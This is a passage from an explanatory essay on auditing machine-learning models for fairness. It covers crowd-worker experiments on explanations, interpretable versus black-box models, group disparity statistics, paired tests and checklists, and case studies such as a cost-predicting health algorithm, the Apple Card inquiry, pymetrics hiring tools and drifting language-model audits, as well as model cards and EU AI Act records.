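| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Measured gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The last row assumes a person who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, regardless of race. With only four candidates of each race, one guess changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points, so large gaps are common even without bias. With 16 candidates of each race, one guess changes it by about 6 points. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the gaps they measured are no larger than chance would produce.

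The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the fairness charts. But the charts can't have helped people recognise good advice, because the researchers generated the charts from random numbers and made the recommendations right only half the time. If the charts had a real effect, it probably came from reminding people that a model can be biased, which a written warning might do just as well.

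### Crowd workers and auditors

Most of these fairness experiments recruited participants online. Dodge and colleagues' participants spent an average of 18 minutes on the study and received $3, and the researchers acknowledge that these people stood in for judges. Online participants are a reasonable choice for studying how the public feels about a model, since most people affected by one are not experts either.

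Crowd workers are poor substitutes for auditors in experiments on explanations. A crowd worker usually sees a few cases and gives an impression, while an auditor can ask for thousands of decisions, count them by group and run the model on altered cases. An auditor also has to apply a standard set by a law or an employer, such as a ban on racial discrimination, whereas a crowd worker who thinks race is an acceptable factor can rate a model as fair even if it uses race.

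Expertise may help only to a limited extent. More experienced people read the charts better in the 2020 survey, but experience with machine learning did not seem to stop people from settling for quick, wrong answers in the 2024 experiment. Neither study tested professional auditors, who have more time and may lose their reputation if they miss something.

A better experiment would give auditors several models, only some of which met a stated fairness measure. All the auditors could count outcomes and run the models, but only half would receive explanations. Comparing the two groups' verdicts would show whether explanations helped auditors who could already test the models directly.

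## Testing and documentation in place of explanation

An auditor who can count a model's decisions and run it on new cases may not need an explanation. Regulators approve medicines because trials show they work, even when nobody knows how, and some medical ethicists think hospitals should accept machine-learning models on the same terms. On this view, people can establish that a system is safe and fair by testing what it does and recording how its developers built it.

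### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had some reason to expect each to work.

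By the same argument, developers should name a machine-learning model's exact task, test the model on data from several places, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep checking it afterwards. A hospital should use the model only for that task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

People who hold this view interpret the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. They argue that a model that gives asthmatic patients a low risk of death is correct about patients who receive the usual intensive care. It becomes dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide who can do without that care, a different task that needs its own test. This is a good point, but someone reading the rule saw the danger before any patient was at risk, while a trial of the second task might have exposed it only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home.

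Some proponents call a preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which affects how much good each system does. Suppose doctors alone are right for 75% of patients, a black box for 90% and an interpretable model for 85%. If doctors always follow the interpretable model but follow the black box only half the time, they will be right for 85% of patients with the interpretable model and 82.5% with the black box.

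Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, want interpretability alongside empirical testing. They argue that current methods for appraising drugs aren't fully adequate for models that make decisions in place of clinicians, and that treating a model's recommendation like a human instruction undermines legal precedents on medical negligence. They also think explainable algorithms may make biases easier to find.

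### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should replace black boxes with interpretable models rather than trust or explain them. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and its readers can't tell when. Even an explanation that always matches the black box's output may use different features. For example, someone could imitate a model that uses age and criminal history with a rule that uses race, and then wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

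Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake on their form (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Yet a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin sees the lack of profit in such a simple model as a major obstacle to its use.

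The main disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* also suggests that black boxes are probably no more accurate than interpretable models on typical lending data.

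Not every lending dataset fits this pattern. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. An interpretable model had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792, a difference that would matter to a lender. A more careful search for an interpretable model might have narrowed the gap.

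Alcarva's results also show that interpretability doesn't make a model fair. The interpretable model used no sensitive attributes, but a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions was only 0.67 of the comparison group's. The ratio was 0.58 for the neural network. Reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. A lender that follows Rudin's advice therefore still has to compare its decision rates across groups.

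### Approval rates and error rates by group

Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the lender's formula samples 100 applicants from each group and finds that the lender approved 80 from group A and 30 from group B. The gap is 50 percentage points, but another sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.061

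or 6.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 38 to 62 points. Making it half as wide would take four times as many applicants.

US employment regulators combine the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. A hiring process has an adverse impact on a group if it fails the rule for that group and z is at least 1.96, where

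z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The table applies the test to three possible samples of loan decisions.

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | z | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.38 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.81 | 2.4 | No, the ratio is too high |
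| 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.75 | 1.4 | No, the sample is too small |

The last row doesn't show that the lender treats the groups equally. With so few applicants, chance could easily produce a large difference or make a large disparity look small.

Comparing error rates takes more data, because each rate is calculated from only some of the applicants. If 30 of the 100 people sampled from group B would repay and the lender refuses six of those 30, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The lender's records also lack outcomes for anyone it refused.

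Tests for rare failures raise a similar problem. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 random trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the cases the model will be used on.

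### Paired inputs and behavioural checklists

A paired test runs a model on two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as the name on a CV. Because everything else is the same, small differences in treatment are much easier to detect. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs. The model treats both applicants alike in 940 pairs, accepts only the applicant with the group A name in 45, and accepts only the one with the group B name in 15. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.5. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 unrelated applicants from each group, with about half of them accepted, the interval around the same gap would have been about −1.4 to 7.4.

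*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used this method on 14 language models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps, of up to 12 points, after adding realistic company details, so an auditor should use prompts like the employer's own.

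Paired tests are better suited to detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact, which they detect poorly. Changing only an applicant's group never changes the postcode lender's decision, so the lender would pass a paired test on group despite its 50-point gap in approvals. In an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus also warn that few aspects of a complex attribute such as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Such experiments can therefore underestimate discrimination.

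A behavioural checklist extends the idea to many kinds of mistake. A team led by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who had also led the work on LIME, published the best-known version, CheckList, in 2020. CheckList users write three kinds of test, illustrated here with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum ability | The model classifies "The food was not good" as negative |
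| Invariance | Changing the name of the city doesn't change the answer |
| Direction | Adding "I hated it" doesn't make the answer more positive |

A template can turn each test into hundreds of sentences, so developers learn how often the model fails as well as whether it can. In the team's experiment, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as those who didn't. Most experiments with explanations have produced weaker results, although users of a checklist can find only the kinds of fault they thought to test for.

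### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for extra help with complex health needs. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the risk scores from one widely used algorithm with patients' health. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

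The algorithm predicted health-care costs, not illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need even when it predicted their costs accurately.

A feature attribution would probably not have exposed this, because it would have described how the inputs affected the predicted cost, and every input might have looked medically sensible. An outcome test that compared predictions with actual costs would have missed the fault too. If a Black patient and a white patient had each been predicted to cost $5,000 and had each gone on to cost that much, an auditor would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault because they compared the scores with a better measure of what the programme was for.

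Finding the cause also depended on knowing how the developers had built the algorithm. According to the article's opening, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, researchers can only guess why an algorithm produces a disparity if they lack access to its training data, objective and prediction method. In this case, a chart of the algorithm's inputs would have been less informative than a one-line record that it predicted costs.

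In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) conclude from the case that audits should also examine who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought a proxy such as cost represented the real goal. Otherwise, an audit may approve a system that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, soon raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

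The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The department's statisticians used regression to analyse applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one was named on the mortgage or one had many more credit accounts.

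Cickovic and Serafino cite the case, in which women appeared to receive lower limits than men with similar profiles, as an outcome that attribution methods struggle to explain. A few striking examples were poor evidence about hundreds of thousands of applicants, and the official inquiry suggests that the profiles were less similar than they appeared.

However, the inquiry doesn't show that women and men received the same credit overall, because comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics leaves out any disparity that comes from those characteristics. In the lending example, applicants with the same income and postcode always get the same decision, so a regression that adjusted for both would find no effect of group, even though the groups' approval rates are 80% and 30%. That adjustment is appropriate only if the characteristics are legitimate grounds for a decision. The department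 said that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem and that the rules on credit scoring needed strengthening.

At the department's request, the bank also identified the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained, such as debts, income or missed payments, and none of these factors was unlawful. But the bank hadn't given customers these reasons when they asked. A customer-service agent couldn't explain the entrepreneur's case, and the law required reasons only for refusals, not for low limits. The department concluded that better transparency could have reduced the confusion.

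### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's employees from other players, and the model recommends or rejects each applicant. The study's data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

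Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the company's own researchers had reported similar results. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found that the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the model disadvantaged them. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

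Averages can hide such differences because the differences cancel out. Suppose a model recommends 80% of group A and 40% of group B for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applicants to both, each has an overall rate of 60%. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a similar example in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

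Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Without correction, 17.6% of positions would have counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants. The 10.62% figure comes from a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The true number may be higher, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

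New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit. The city's guidance includes an example that appears to combine data from several employers before calculating the ratios, so a tool like this one could pass the audit while failing the four-fifths rule for particular jobs. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm, rather than the vendor, bears the legal risk.

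Auditing each employer separately would still miss people who are rejected everywhere they apply, because no single employer's data would show it. Some people applied to several positions that used pymetrics models, and pymetrics reused their game results for up to 330 days. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

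Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the tool serves a business need, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. The legal standard may also change, since a 2025 executive order put liability for disparate impact under review.

### Audits that go out of date

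A drug trial remains informative for years partly because the drug's chemistry stays the same. A company that uses a language model over the internet can't count on its tests of the model remaining informative, because the provider can change the model without changing its name.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests, covering 216 founder profiles 25 times each, to an OpenAI model under the same name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that. The table gives some of the effects, measured as the difference in average investment divided by its standard deviation.

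| Effect on investment | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The overall pattern of nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but no single effect did on the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once. This is fairly strong evidence that something changed, but weak evidence that any particular bias grew or shrank. The 2025 replies also don't include the version of the model that produced them, so nobody can say what the provider altered.

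The direction of the bias was more stable. In all 16 test runs, which covered models from five providers, the model favoured founders from elite universities. An investor relying on an old audit would therefore still have known about this preference, but could have been wrong about its size or form. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave such founders more money when it invested, while its successor mostly invested in them more often.

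Three of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025 were no longer available in the same way a year later. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of such changes, but an audit under the New York law can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini recommends that every reply identify the exact version of the model and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

An auditor also has to know that the answers are genuine. A dishonest company could send back the model's response to a more favourable applicant instead of the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to a model's inner layers was decisive for detecting the substitution. This result supports giving auditors such access, but not necessarily requiring explanations that a person can read.

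### Model cards, datasheets and the EU's records

An auditor can learn things from documentation that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as where the labels came from. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, and a team led by Margaret Mitchell, which included Gebru, proposed model cards. Both formats are now standard. The EU's AI Act makes records compulsory for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit.

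| Record | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how people collected it, who or what it covers, the source of its labels, suitable uses |
| Model card | A trained model | Intended uses, training and test data, performance for different groups, known limits |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | A high-risk system | Design choices, data, risk management, human oversight, signed and dated test reports |
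| Logs under the AI Act | A system in use | Events that the system records automatically while it runs |

The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe this assessment as covering the context of use, the groups affected, the risks, and the arrangements for reducing harm and correcting mistakes. Involving the affected groups is encouraged only "where appropriate".

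The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, among others. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed in content. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the EU has only gained time.

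A datasheet or model card would have been useful in several of the cases above. A model card for the health-care algorithm would have listed cost as its prediction target. A datasheet for the COVID-19 X-rays would have shown that the positive and negative images came from different places, the fact that led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect a shortcut. But someone would still have had to read these records and see why the information mattered.

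### How complete the records are

Many published model cards leave out the information an auditor most needs. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A reader would look in the limitations and evaluation sections for defects and differences between groups.

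A complete card can still be wrong, and there is much less evidence about whether cards are accurate than about whether they are complete. To check a card, someone has to repeat the tests behind its performance figures and go back to the people who made the labels to confirm its account of them. Deng and colleagues' review of industry studies found that companies increasingly use documentation, toolkits and guidelines, but that these often don't fit particular products or ways of working. Developers given a form that doesn't suit their product may treat it as a formality, as some managers did with explanations.

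Compliance with New York City's law also appears low. Soon after enforcement began in 2023, a team led by Lucas Wright had 155 student investigators look for the notices and audit summaries that the law requires employers to publish. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice telling applicants about the tool.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may be ignoring the law, may have concluded that it doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool. Wright's team called this "null compliance", and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a reason for the law's limited effect. An employer whose audit looks bad could also decide that its tool falls outside the law and not publish the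 audit, so the published audits may be unusually favourable.

### Finding causes, choosing tests and giving reasons

An outcome test can show a disparity without showing its cause. According to Stanford's news report on the hiring study (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Someone with access to the models could use Lundberg's decomposition to see which game results account for the gap in scores for a particular job. They could then retrain the model without those results and count the recommendations again. The decomposition might identify the wrong game results, but the new count would show whether the change had worked.

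Explanations can also suggest tests that nobody had thought of. Paired inputs and checklists cover only the attributes and mistakes that someone listed in advance, and nobody would have listed the copyright tag on the horse photographs before a heat map highlighted it. An explanation can be useful for this purpose even if it is often wrong, as long as each suggestion takes little effort to test.

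Finally, people affected by a decision may want reasons for it or have a legal right to them. The Apple Card regression covered nearly 400,000 applicants, but it couldn't show why a particular applicant's limit was low. An applicant could learn this from the bank's list of factors, which might also have helped her notice a mistake in her credit record. In 2020, Apple and the bank began inviting some refused applicants to join a programme that set out steps towards approval, such as paying on time and reducing debt. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.
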